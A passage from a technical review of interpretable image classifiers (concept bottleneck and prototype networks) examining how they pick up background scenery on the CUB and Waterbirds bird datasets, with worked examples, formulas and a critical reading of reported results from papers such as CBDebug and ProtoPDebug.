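A network can predict a missing bill because certain bird attributes often occur together. Heidemann and colleagues found that the strongest correlations between CUB's attributes were between neighbouring parts of the same colour, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. Of the 5,095 pairs they could evaluate, 119 had correlations above 0.6. For these pairs, the network was less accurate on birds that had one attribute without the other, which would be expected if it sometimes used one attribute to predict the other.

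They then reproduced the effect with computer-generated shapes. When rings and icospheres (balls made of flat triangles) always appeared together in training, the network learned to recognise the rings and used them to predict the icospheres. When the two appeared separately in test pictures, it was right about rings 99.5% of the time and about icospheres 43.1%. With plenty of training data, the effect appeared only when the shapes' correlation was about 0.9 or higher, but with less data it appeared at lower correlations. CUB has too few training photographs per species to offer much protection against it.

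Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of the species information in attribute scores comes from outside a small part of the image. They compared a ResNet-50 with BagNets, networks in which each feature depends on a single small patch. They trained the networks on attributes alone, then fitted a linear classifier to the attribute scores to see how well they identified the species.

| Network | Patch size in pixels | Species accuracy from attribute scores | Attribute accuracy |
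|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the picture | 72% | 95.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 43% | 90.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 32% | 84.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 16% | 76.2% |

Confining features to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy to close to the 37.5% that can be reached from the workers' own answers. Part of the drop occurs because small patches also make it harder to see the shape of a bill or the pattern on a wing. Changing the network may also alter more than the patch size. Even so, species accuracy falls by 29 points while attribute accuracy falls by about 5, which suggests that much of the species information in the usual scores isn't needed to predict the attributes.

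Joint training reintroduced species information into the bottleneck. With BagNet-33, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered attribute accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Small patches also let a researcher trace each score to the place that produced it, without a heat map. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that place lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in pictures 224 pixels wide. It did 80% of the time for head and bill attributes, but only 21% for wing attributes, 18% for body attributes and 1% for tail attributes. The network was mostly using the head to predict the attributes of other parts, because the head is the best clue to the species and class-level labels give every bird of a species the same attributes. Training on labels for individual photographs reduced this bias, with 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but tails and legs remained below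 10%.

### Evidence from elsewhere on the bird

None of these audits shows that attribute scores rely on the background. A tail-colour score that doesn't depend on the tail may depend on the head, the breast or the water, but most of the evidence points to other parts of the bird. Raman and colleagues suggest that their networks predict the tail's colour from the head or body, and the heat maps for "wing pattern" covered the bird, not its surroundings.

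Several of the tests also used images with little background. Huang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the box around the bird, and Saralajew and colleagues used a similar crop when they compared patch sizes. The drop from 72% to 43% therefore mostly concerns what lies inside or near that box. Raman and colleagues used whole photographs and blacked out areas that included some background next to each body part, but they never changed the background by itself.

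Still, the audits make background reliance more plausible. They show that a network trained on attribute labels can predict an attribute without looking at the named part. The training pressures that lead it to use the head in place of the tail would also lead it to use any scenery that helped to identify the species.

A measure that Raman and colleagues applied to their artificial shapes could settle the question. For a score *g*ⱼ and a picture *x*, it is

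max |*g*ⱼ(*x′*) − *g*ⱼ(*x*)|

where *x′* may differ from *x* only outside the region that matters for concept *j*. If that region is the whole bird, as marked by CUB's outline masks, the formula measures how far the background alone can move each attribute score. Using real scenes for *x′*, instead of worst-case noise, would make it a background swap of the kind researchers already use on ordinary classifiers. The attribute errors on TravelingBirds come closest to such a test, but they average over all 112 attributes and so don't show which ones the scenery affects.

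Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five joint bottlenecks separately on CUB, then combined the first stage of one with the second stage of another. Species accuracy fell by only about half a point on average. If the two stages of a model had used "orange beak" to encode something else specific to that model, a second stage from another model could not have used it correctly. But in a simpler artificial task with weak training on the concepts, accuracy fell to chance after the exchange.

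But five networks trained on the same photographs can all learn the same shortcut. If each used the sea as evidence for a hooked bill, they would remain interchangeable. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez themselves note that if wings always appeared against a blue background, a detector trained with concept labels might still use the blue as evidence for wings.

### When leakage is useful

Not everyone agrees that leakage is a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate it makes bottlenecks impractical, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A list is complete if the picture adds nothing about the label once the concepts are known:

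*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0

A model that predicts strictly from its concepts will struggle to identify reptiles if none of those concepts covers scales. On CUB, removing attributes harms bottlenecks that limit leakage, such as independent ones, more than those that allow it. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes keeping what he calls benign leakage, while training the model to also predict the right label when a user has set every concept to its true value.

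This is a reasonable defence of letting a score carry the exact shade of a wing, but it is less convincing for scenery, which is also missing from the attribute list and raises accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Neither accuracy nor a leakage score distinguishes wing shade from scenery. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a concern, but treats them as a general weakness of neural networks that researchers should study separately. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign when the list is incomplete, but argue that researchers must find out where the extra information comes from before crediting the concepts with the accuracy.

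Users can limit the background's influence to some extent by correcting the attribute scores. In the basic design, the second stage predicts the species from these scores alone, so the background can't affect the prediction once a user has set them all by hand. If the user corrects only a few, the background can still affect the prediction through the others.

Designs with more room for extra information lose some of that protection. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a list of numbers and shows the user a single score derived from it. Saralajew and colleagues found that such a model identified 76.9% of birds, while a linear classifier given only the displayed scores identified 69.7%. When they blurred the body part that an attribute describes, the attribute's score fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the scores would have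 given a user little idea why.

### Tying each attribute to its body part

Improving locality does not have to reduce accuracy much. Huang and colleagues replaced the step that averages features over the whole picture with comparisons between individual locations and stored features of bird parts. They also added training terms that keep features aligned with their place in the picture. Together, these changes raised their benchmark scores to between 42.4% and 70.5%, and species accuracy matched or exceeded that of the standard bottleneck.

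*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) connects each of 293 attributes only to the model component assigned to its body part, so a wing-colour score cannot use the beak component. The other 19 attributes, which describe overall size and shape, use the whole bird. A separate gate, trained to tell bird from background, reduces the weight of image patches outside the bird. Marking body parts on about 27 training photographs, 0.5% of the total, raised the model's pointing accuracy from near chance to roughly three quarters of that achieved with full annotation. Species accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the fully annotated version.

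Of these remedies, only the gate directly addresses background scenery, but it acts on the features of a vision transformer that has already processed the whole image. An attribute confined to the wing could therefore still depend on the water behind the bird, as with the late masking that Aniraj and colleagues tested.

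## Concept bottlenecks that include scene concepts

A concept bottleneck can show reliance on scenery if its concept list includes words such as "lake" and "forest" alongside "hooked beak". Such lists are easy to build with CLIP, which can score any phrase for any picture, so nobody has to label concepts in the training images.

### Reading and deleting a weight

In the usual version, each concept score is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the phrase, and a linear layer combines the scores. Take an invented classifier with only two concepts:

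waterbird score = 4 × "lake" + 2 × "duck-like body" − 2.5

It answers "waterbird" if the total is above zero and "landbird" otherwise.

| Picture | "lake" | "duck-like body" | Total | Total without "lake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| Duck in a forest | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Sparrow over a lake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Sparrow in a forest | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 | −2.3 |

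The large weight on "lake" shows that the classifier relies on it, and the classifier gets both mismatched pictures wrong. If an analyst tests this diagnosis by deleting the weight, the classifier labels every picture "landbird". The "duck-like body" scores still separate the ducks from the sparrows perfectly, but the −2.5 was fitted to totals that included "lake". Replacing it with −1 would make all four answers right. Accuracy after a deletion therefore depends on both the information lost and whether the cutoff still fits.

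Weights are informative only if there are few of them. *VLG-CBM* (2024) gives a bird example in which the five highest-ranked phrases of an earlier bottleneck contribute 0.02 each and all its other phrases together contribute 41.25. Researchers therefore often limit a bottleneck to about five or ten concepts per class.

Even a short list of weighted concepts can include one that has no effect of its own on the class score. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) simulated a class score that depends on only one concept. The score stays at zero until the concept reaches 0.5 and then rises steeply, so a straight line explains only 80% of the variation. Adding a second concept that reflects low values of the first raises this to 94%, so the linear layer gives the second concept weight too. "Lake" could likewise get a weight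 because it helps the linear layer fit the effect of "duck-like body".

Some designers remove scene concepts from the concept list before training. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) collects 444 visual attributes for Waterbirds, then filters out the potentially spurious ones. This may reduce reliance on the background, but it also removes the concepts that would have revealed any remaining reliance.

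### Flagging scenery on Waterbirds

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) kept scene concepts in the concept set so that people could find them. The set's 533 phrases combine a general list of textures, objects and places with CUB's attributes in plain words. They added the attributes because no concepts in the general list distinguished waterbirds from landbirds well. With that list alone, a reviewer might have had to delete every concept the model used.

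They trained three copies of a linear bottleneck on top of an unchanged CLIP network, each using roughly 10 to 30 of the phrases. "Harbor" and "lake" were among the top five concepts for waterbirds, and "forest" and "tree" were among those for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy averaged only 25.8%, so in this case the prominent scene concepts accompanied a serious failure on mismatched pictures.

Six computer science graduate students then reviewed the concepts and flagged those that seemed spurious. The instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves in snow and mentioned that the list had been seeded with potentially spurious candidates. This made scenery easier to pick out than it would have been unprompted. Two students reviewed each copy, and their agreement averaged 51.4%. If this is the percentage of matching yes-or-no answers, coin flips would produce about the same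 agreement.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, also flagged spurious concepts. Its prompt defined a spurious concept as one that isn't a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label through dataset bias, and gave background scenery as an example. The model flagged more concepts than the students did.

CBDebug, the repair method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, uses the flagged concepts as a substitute for scene labels. For every training picture, it takes the label *y* and the scores *v* for the flagged concepts. It then makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks the link between bird and scene, and trains a small classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs from real ones. If *η*(*y*, *v*) is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the picture gets the weight

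*u* = *η*(*y*, *v*) / (1 − *η*(*y*, *v*))

A waterbird with a high "forest" score is rarer in the real data than in the shuffled data, so it gets a large weight. With one student's flags, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land, 0.6 for waterbirds on water, 2.9 for landbirds on water and 1.1 for landbirds on land. Multiplying the group sizes by these weights raises the share of waterbirds that are on land from 5% to about 39% and lowers the share of landbirds that are on land from 95% to about 88%. After this weighting, the scene still predicts the label, but much less strongly.

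CBDebug also blends a picture of a flagged concept, at 25% strength, into pictures with low weights. A duck on a lake might get a faint overlay of bamboo and keep the label "waterbird". Finally, CBDebug retrains the last layer.

| Treatment | Worst group, students' flags | Worst group, GPT-3.5's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Deletion only | 13.9% | 2.5% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 38.0% |
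| Blended pictures only | 25.9% | 32.9% |
| Reweighting only | 55.6% | 61.9% |
| CBDebug (both) | 51.9% | 58.3% |

Deleting the scene concepts alone lowered accuracy on the worst group. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the model had relied on scenery instead of useful bird concepts, which left it little to classify with after the deletion. A cutoff that no longer fits, as in the invented example, would have a similar effect.

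Ordinary retraining helped a little, but the model then used other concepts for the same scenes. "Water" appeared among the top concepts for waterbirds and "bamboo" among those for landbirds. The students had seen only the concepts that the model was using, and the full vocabulary contained many near-synonyms, so deleting "lake" still left "water" available.

Reweighting avoids this problem because it changes the training data. Once water scenes predict the label less well, the concept "water" becomes less useful to the classifier, whether or not anyone flagged it. This may also explain why the method worked even though the students disagreed, since a few scene concepts are enough to tell a lake from a forest.

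The results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 15 points for reweighting, so the ranking of the two best treatments is uncertain. Their gains of 26 to 36 points are harder to attribute to chance. But the best result, 61.9%, is only about what Sagawa and colleagues got from an ordinary network without repair.

After CBDebug, the top concepts for waterbirds were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". Enouen and Galhotra regard these as relevant to the task, but orange napes are not typical of ducks and gulls. CLIP compares the phrase "orange nape" with the whole picture, so its score might reflect something in the scene.

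### Keeping only the bird concepts

Bénard and colleagues tested what a bottleneck can do with bird concepts alone. Their model, the Hoeffding concept bottleneck, replaces each weight with a curve:

class score = *b* + *f*₁(*c*₁) + *f*₂(*c*₂) + …

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are concept scores, rescaled so that the lowest value in the training set is 0 and the highest is 1. The method first fits gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. It then splits their combined output into one curve per concept using the Hoeffding decomposition, whose constraints make the split unique and give a flat curve to any concept that adds no information to the others.

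This makes the false alarm in the simulation less likely. Bénard and colleagues added noisy, truncated copies of real concepts to the Waterbirds list. These copies made up 86% of the concepts in a ten-concept linear model and 6% in the Hoeffding model. But the constraints only remove redundant concepts. They keep a spurious concept like "lake" because it helps to predict the label in the training data.

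The Hoeffding model selected ten concepts for each class from the same 533 phrases. Bénard and colleagues sorted them by hand into four bird concepts, such as "duck-like body" and "tree-clinging-like body", and six background concepts. The background concepts were "harbor", "lake", "sea", "tree" and "lacelike", plus "matted" for landbirds and "porous" for waterbirds. They then removed one kind of concept, either by deleting its contributions or by retraining the model without it, and did the same with a linear model.

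| Model and concepts kept | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all | 61.2% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 88.3% |
| Linear, bird only, others deleted | 0.0% (as printed) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% (as printed) |
| Linear, bird only, retrained | 74.5% | 35.2% | 99.6% | 77.3% |
| Linear, background only, others deleted | 61.6% | 7.3% | 99.7% | 83.0% |
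| Linear, background only, retrained | 50.1% | 14.6% | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| Hoeffding, all | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Hoeffding, bird only, others deleted | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100.0% | 36.1% |
| Hoeffding, bird only, retrained | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% |
| Hoeffding, background only, others deleted | 45.5% | 22.1% | 99.1% | 89.9% |
| Hoeffding, background only, retrained | 47.6% | 23.2% | 99.1% | 90.0% |

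The second row is probably wrong. As printed, it describes a classifier that is right on every matched picture and wrong on every mismatched one, and so distinguishes land from water perfectly. Yet Bénard and colleagues call this classifier trivial and left with no useful signal. That description fits a classifier that always answers "landbird", which would score 100% on both landbird groups and 0% on both waterbird groups. Both patterns average 50%, the overall accuracy in the paper. The constant answer is much more plausible, because only bird concepts remained and the model hadn't tracked the scene this closely even with every scene concept available. Swapping the two marked figures would produce the constant-answer pattern. The row is therefore not good evidence that bird concepts carry scene information.

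The Hoeffding model shows the calibration problem more clearly. Its curves all start at zero, so deleting a concept's contribution has the same effect as giving every image the lowest score for that concept. With "lake", "sea" and "harbor" at their minimum, the model predicts "landbird" too often. On water backgrounds, it correctly classifies about 97.7% of landbirds but only 36.1% of waterbirds. It still distinguishes the birds to some extent, since it predicts "waterbird" for only 2.3% of those landbirds, but its cutoff is no longer calibrated.

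Both models did better on both mismatched groups, by 6 to 13 points, after they were retrained with bird concepts only. This is good evidence that they had relied on the background concepts. The figures don't support Bénard and colleagues' further conclusion that bird concepts are sufficient for robust classification when the scenery changes. The retrained linear model recognises 77.3% of waterbirds on water and 35.2% of those on land, a gap of 42 points, although the names of its concepts suggest that it doesn't use the scenery. The gap in the Hoeffding model is 41 points.

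This is likely because CLIP's vector for a picture mixes bird and scene, so a lake can raise the score for "duck-like body". *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar limit for corrupted images. Pruning the concepts most affected by corruption does not fully fix the problem, partly because corruption also damages the vector from which the model computes every score.

The background concepts don't capture only the background either. When the Hoeffding model was retrained on them alone, it predicted "waterbird" for 90.0% of waterbirds on water but only 52.4% of landbirds on water. Both groups have the same kinds of scenes, so the difference must come largely from the birds. "Lacelike" and "matted" could easily describe plumage, and the "lake" score may rise when the picture contains a duck.

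A collapse in accuracy after concepts are deleted can also exaggerate how much a model relied on them. In another experiment, Bénard and colleagues trained models on photographs in which beds mostly appeared with cats, then tested them on beds with dogs. Deleting the spurious concepts lowered the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%, and the Hoeffding model's only from 87% to 82%. They conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut, but before the deletion it had recognised most of the beds with no cat in the picture. Perhaps the "cat" score also responds to dogs, or the cutoff no longer fit after the deletion, as happened on Waterbirds.

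### Tying each concept to a region

If CLIP mixes bird and scene when it scores the whole picture, scoring parts of the picture separately should help. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) built SEG-MIL-CBM, a bottleneck that does this. CLIP first selects the concepts that best fit the picture. A second pretrained model draws boxes around where they appear, and a third cuts out the exact shapes. The classifier then computes concept scores for each cut-out as a separate image.

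For class *y*, the final score is

ℓ*y* = Σ *α*ᵢ,*y* · *g*ᵢ,*y*

where *g*ᵢ,*y* is the support that segment *i* gives the class, based on its concept scores, and *α*ᵢ,*y* is a learned attention weight. The attention weights for a class add up to 1. If a gull segment has a support of 3 and an attention weight of 0.7, and a sea segment has 2 and 0.3, the gull contributes 2.1 and the sea 0.6. The explanation lists these contributions and the concepts behind them, so a user can see how much of the score came from the sea.

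The cutting happens before the network computes features, as in the early masking that Aniraj and colleagues tested, so the sea's pixels can't alter the concept scores of a cleanly cut gull. But a sea segment can still draw attention away from the gull, and a poor cut leaves water around the bird.

| Bottleneck on Waterbirds | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM (whole picture) | 81.8% | 54.6% |
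| Post-hoc CBM (whole picture) | 80.6% | 57.9% |
| SALF-CBM (concept maps) | 78.9% | 65.1% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM (segments) | 85.7% | 72.0% |

The post-hoc CBM is the same type of bottleneck that Enouen and Galhotra started from, but its worst-group accuracy here is 32 points higher than theirs. Vocabulary and training settings evidently affect accuracy a lot, so comparisons across papers are unreliable. Eisenberg and colleagues also used group labels to choose settings for SEG-MIL-CBM, but not to train it.

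Using segments explains only part of the improvement. In a version with a different base network, Eisenberg and colleagues replaced the segments with a single one covering the whole picture, and worst-group accuracy fell from 71.3% to 68.7%. Averaging the segments without learned attention gave 66.5%. Dropping the training term that aligns the concept scores with CLIP's made no clear difference (72.0%), so the accuracy doesn't depend on the concepts keeping their meaning.

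The trained model was also tested on 1,000 pictures with parts filled in. With all the segments, its worst-group accuracy was 70.5%. When it saw only the combined area of the segments as one image, worst-group accuracy rose to 78.1%, while average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 84.1%. With only the pixels outside that area, worst-group accuracy fell to 30.3%. The test separates bird from background imperfectly because the segments come from automatic tools instead of CUB's outline masks and may include scenery.

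On ordinary CUB photographs, the regions in the explanation matched the model's behaviour fairly well. Keeping only the highest-ranked segment preserved the prediction for 90.5% of pictures, compared with 68.2% for a random segment. But ranking segments by attention alone did equally well, so this result doesn't show whether the concept names are right. To check the names, Eisenberg and colleagues matched them with CUB's attributes and measured how highly the explanation ranked the attributes that workers had marked as present. The explanation scored 18.4, compared with 11.2 for a random order and 100 for a perfect one. A user could therefore trust the highlighted region more than the name attached to it.

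## Prototype networks and background prototypes

Prototype networks explain predictions with patches of training images instead of named concepts, so scenery can appear in an explanation even if nobody has named it. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which most later work builds on, and tested it on CUB. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype networks, gives three reasons for considering ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the training data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but the third depends on training, and a network trained on bird photographs can learn prototypes that show sky.

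### From photograph to class score

Convolutional layers first turn the photograph, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, into a grid of 7 × 7 positions. Each position has a list of 128 to 512 numbers, called a feature, that roughly describes what the photograph shows there. A prototype is a list of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, or 2,000 for all of CUB.

For each prototype *p*, the network measures the squared distance to the feature *z* at every position and converts it into a similarity:

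sim(*z*, *p*) = log [(‖*z* − *p*‖² + 1) / (‖*z* − *p*‖² + *ε*)]

The small constant *ε* keeps the result finite when the match is perfect. The similarity is high for nearly identical features and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The network keeps only the best match among the 49 positions and combines the results in a weighted sum:

score for species *k* = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ · max over *z* of sim(*z*, *p*ⱼ)

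where *w*ₖⱼ is the weight of prototype *j* for species *k*. Because of the maximum, one good match anywhere in the picture is enough. A patch of sky in the corner can count as much as a head in the centre.

Chen and colleagues show the score sheet for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matches a head prototype with a similarity of 6.499, which is multiplied by a weight of 1.180 to give 7.669 points. The wing adds another 4.950. The total is 32.736 points for the red-bellied woodpecker and 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. Without the head's points, the red-bellied woodpecker would still lead with about 25. A background patch could likewise appear on a score sheet without changing the classification, so a reader has to check how many points it contributes.

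### A sky prototype that decides the class

Take an invented network with two species, two prototypes for each, and *ε* = 0.01. The photograph shows a flycatcher on a wire against a clear sky. At four of the grid positions, the squared distances to the swallow's sky prototype are 0.02, 0.05, 0.9 and 1.2, which give similarities of 3.53, 2.86, 0.74 and 0.60. If no other position matches better, the network keeps 3.53. It does the same for the other prototypes:

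| Prototype | Species | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Swallow | 0.02 | 3.53 |
| Forked tail | Swallow | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Wing bars | Flycatcher | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Branch | Flycatcher | 1.2 | 0.60 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other, as at the start of ProtoPNet's training, the swallow scores 3.53 + 0.74 − 0.5 × (2.30 + 0.60), or about 2.8, and the flycatcher about 0.8. The network therefore classifies the bird as a swallow, although it has a flycatcher's wing bars and no forked tail. Without the sky prototype, the swallow would score −0.7 and the flycatcher 2.5, so the network would classify the bird correctly.

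The explanation for this mistake would show a patch of sky next to another patch of sky and list that match as the largest contribution. A bottleneck built from bird attributes would have hidden the same influence by labeling it as a body part. The prototype explanation has this advantage only if the evidence comes from the highlighted patch, which is uncertain because a feature at one position also contains information from elsewhere in the picture.

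### What the losses reward

ProtoPNet's training has three stages, which can repeat. In the first, the last layer's weights stay fixed while the convolutional layers and the prototypes change to minimise

classification loss + *λ*₁ · Clst + *λ*₂ · Sep

The clustering loss, Clst, and the separation loss, Sep, are

Clst = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min ‖*z* − *p*‖², over the patches *z* of picture *i* and the prototypes *p* of its own species

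Sep = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ min ‖*z* − *p*‖², over the patches *z* of picture *i* and the prototypes *p* of all other species

where *n* is the number of training pictures. Clst is low when each picture has at least one patch close to a prototype of its species. Sep is low when no patch comes close to another species' prototypes.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature from any training photograph of its species:

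*p*ⱼ ← the *z* that minimises ‖*z* − *p*ⱼ‖

After projection, each prototype corresponds to a real patch that a person can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that projection doesn't change correct predictions made with enough confidence under certain conditions, including that the prototypes move only a little. The third stage refits the last layer and pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero.

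These formulas use only species labels and distances between features, with no bird outlines or part locations. A patch therefore makes a good prototype if similar patches recur in photographs of one species and are missing from the rest. If every albatross photograph included open sea and no other photograph did, a sea prototype would keep both losses low and help with classification. An albatross-head prototype would do no better, and might do worse, because a head looks different from each angle while one stretch of sea looks much like another.

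The separation loss discourages prototypes of scenery that many species share. If blue sky appears behind dozens of species, a sky prototype for one of them lies close to patches in the others' photographs, which raises the loss. The remaining background prototypes mostly show scenery specific to one species, which is also the most useful scenery as a shortcut.

An optional pruning step has the same bias. Chen and colleagues observe that a prototype usually shows background when its nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, and such prototypes can be pruned automatically. This removes background that hardly helps to identify the species, but it would keep a prototype of reeds that appear behind only one species, just as it would keep one of a crest or a wing stripe.

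Most of the original bird experiments couldn't show much of this problem, because Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the box around the bird. On these crops, ProtoPNet reached between 76.1% and 80.2% accuracy depending on the base network, at most 3.5 points below an ordinary network of the same kind. They also trained three of the networks on whole photographs, reaching 72.7% to 75.7%, compared with 78.0% to 80.2% for the same base networks on crops. The extra background evidently didn't make up for the bird being smaller, but these figures don't show whether the networks used that background.

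### Telling a network what to forget

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPDebug, a method for removing background prototypes and other confounders. The paper uses "confounders" to mean features that correlate with a label without causing it. A person inspects the prototypes and marks the bad ones, and the network then trains further with that feedback.

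Deleting a bad prototype is a fragile alternative, as Bontempelli and colleagues explain. If the remaining prototypes can still change, one of them may learn the same patch of sky. If they stay fixed and only the last layer changes, accuracy is usually poor, because a network that relied on the sky is unlikely to have learned good prototypes of the bird.

ProtoPDebug instead keeps a list of forbidden features. For each prototype, it shows the person the training photographs that match it best, five in the bird experiments, with a heat map on each. When the person marks a match as confounded, the program cuts out the region containing 95% of the prototype's activation and stores its feature, *f*. The person can forbid it for one species or for all. The network then trains with an additional term, the forgetting loss:

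forgetting loss = (1/*v*) Σ over species *y* of max sim(*p*, *f*)

Here *v* is the number of species, and the maximum is over all pairs of a prototype *p* of species *y* and a feature *f* forbidden for that species. The loss therefore acts on the most similar pair in each species. Bontempelli and colleagues set *ε* to 10⁻⁸, so a prototype identical to a forbidden feature has a similarity of 18.4. The similarity falls to 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1 and to 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. The loss pushes prototypes well away from the forbidden patch, and because it remains active during later training, it also makes them less likely to return.

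A second term, the remembering loss, rewards prototypes for staying close to patches the person has approved. Bontempelli and colleagues switched it off for birds but used it on chest X-rays, where confounders were so common that the network had trouble finding anything else.

### Coloured squares in three of five classes

In the first bird experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues trained a network with two prototypes per species on the first five species in CUB. They planted a cue in every training photograph of the Black-footed Albatross, the Laysan Albatross and the Crested Auklet by adding a coloured square at a random position, using a different colour for each species. They added no squares to photographs of the Sooty Albatross or the Groove-billed Ani, or to any test photographs.

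The ProtoPDebug paper compares its method with IAIA-BL, an earlier method that corrects ProtoPNet with pixel masks. In IAIA-BL, a person marks the pixels that matter in each annotated photograph. The training loss then penalises the species' own prototypes for any activation outside the marked area, and other species' prototypes for activation anywhere in the picture. Each mask applies only to its own photograph. When a person forbids a green square in ProtoPDebug, the correction covers every photograph of the species. ProtoPDebug needed only three corrections, one for each colour of square.

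Every method fitted the training photographs almost perfectly. On the test photographs, plain ProtoPNet did much worse than a ProtoPNet trained without squares, because its prototypes had learned the squares. IAIA-BL with three masks was no better than plain ProtoPNet. More masks helped, but even with one for every training photograph, IAIA-BL did worse than the network trained without squares. ProtoPDebug matched that network. Bontempelli and colleagues chose the strength of IAIA-BL's penalty by its results on the test set, which should have favoured IAIA-BL, so the comparison looks reasonably fair.

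This tests repair more than detection, since the experimenters knew about the squares from the start and supplied the corrections. One unplanned finding was that ProtoPDebug sometimes relied on the water in the photographs, a natural cue that was not on the forbidden list.

### Branches, sky and a chain

For the second experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for species whose natural backgrounds affected classification. They trained one ProtoPNet on birds with the background removed and another on whole photographs, then tested both on birds pasted onto other species' backgrounds. They compared the networks' F1 scores, which combine the share of a species' birds that a network identifies with the share of its predictions of that species that are correct. They kept the 20 species with the largest F1 gap between the two networks, repeated the comparison among those 20, and gave feedback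 on the five worst affected.

This selection makes the experiment more informative about detection than the planted squares, because a background swap had already indicated that scenery affected the predictions for these species. Before any feedback, the network had learned prototypes showing a confounder for most of the five species, including branches for two and sky for a third.

After the first corrections, the network mostly avoided the same patches but learned new ones. For one species, it stopped using the branches and learned a chain instead. Bontempelli and colleagues accepted all the prototypes after a second round of corrections.

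The chain was in the photographs from the start, but with only two prototypes per species, the first set couldn't show every background cue the network could use. A person who stopped after one round would have missed the chain. A clean set of prototypes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when the training photographs contain several interchangeable cues.

Bontempelli and colleagues used attribution precision to measure whether the prototypes had moved onto the bird. They took the top 5% of pixels in a prototype's heat map and computed the share of the activation in those pixels that fell on the bird.

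| Species | F1, ProtoPNet | F1, ProtoPDebug | Attribution precision, ProtoPNet (two prototypes) | Attribution precision, ProtoPDebug (two prototypes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed Albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Yellow-bellied Flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.92, 0.91 |
| Green Violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Seaside Sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.94, 0.94 |
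| Cliff Swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.84, 0.83 |
| Average as printed | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

The paper reports an average F1 gain of 0.08, but both the averages and the rows differ by 0.06. ProtoPNet's ten values for attribution precision have a mean of 0.72, not the reported 0.68, which would make the gain 0.16 instead of 0.20.

The Green Violetear, a hummingbird, accounts for more than half of the total gain in F1. One of its prototypes had 27% of its strongest activation on the bird before the feedback and 90% after. The other species changed less. Each species has fewer than 30 test photographs, so a single bird could account for a difference of 0.02 or 0.03. Attribution precision improved more, and more consistently, but it measures which parts of the image the heat maps highlight, and these may differ from what the network uses.

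Bontempelli and colleagues switched off projection, the step that lets each prototype be shown as a real image patch. They had noticed that it tended to pull prototypes closer to confounders, and they wanted to avoid putting plain ProtoPNet at a disadvantage. A standard ProtoPNet does use projection, so it may depend on confounders more than these figures suggest.

The species were chosen because their predictions depended on the background, so the results don't show how common background prototypes are across CUB. The study also had no comparison group of species whose predictions stayed the same when the background was swapped. If sky prototypes were just as common for those species, finding one would be poor evidence that a prediction relies on the background.

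### Removing prototypes without retraining

ProtoPDebug must retrain the network after each round. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid this with Proto-RSet, which keeps the convolutional layers and the prototypes fixed and changes only the last layer. Many sets of last-layer weights fit the training data about equally well, and the resulting models are called a Rashomon set. When a user rejects a prototype, Proto-RSet looks for a model in this set that gives that prototype zero weight.

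To make this fast, Donnelly and colleagues approximate the training loss near its minimum:

loss(*w*) ≈ loss(*w*\*) + ½ (*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *w*\*)

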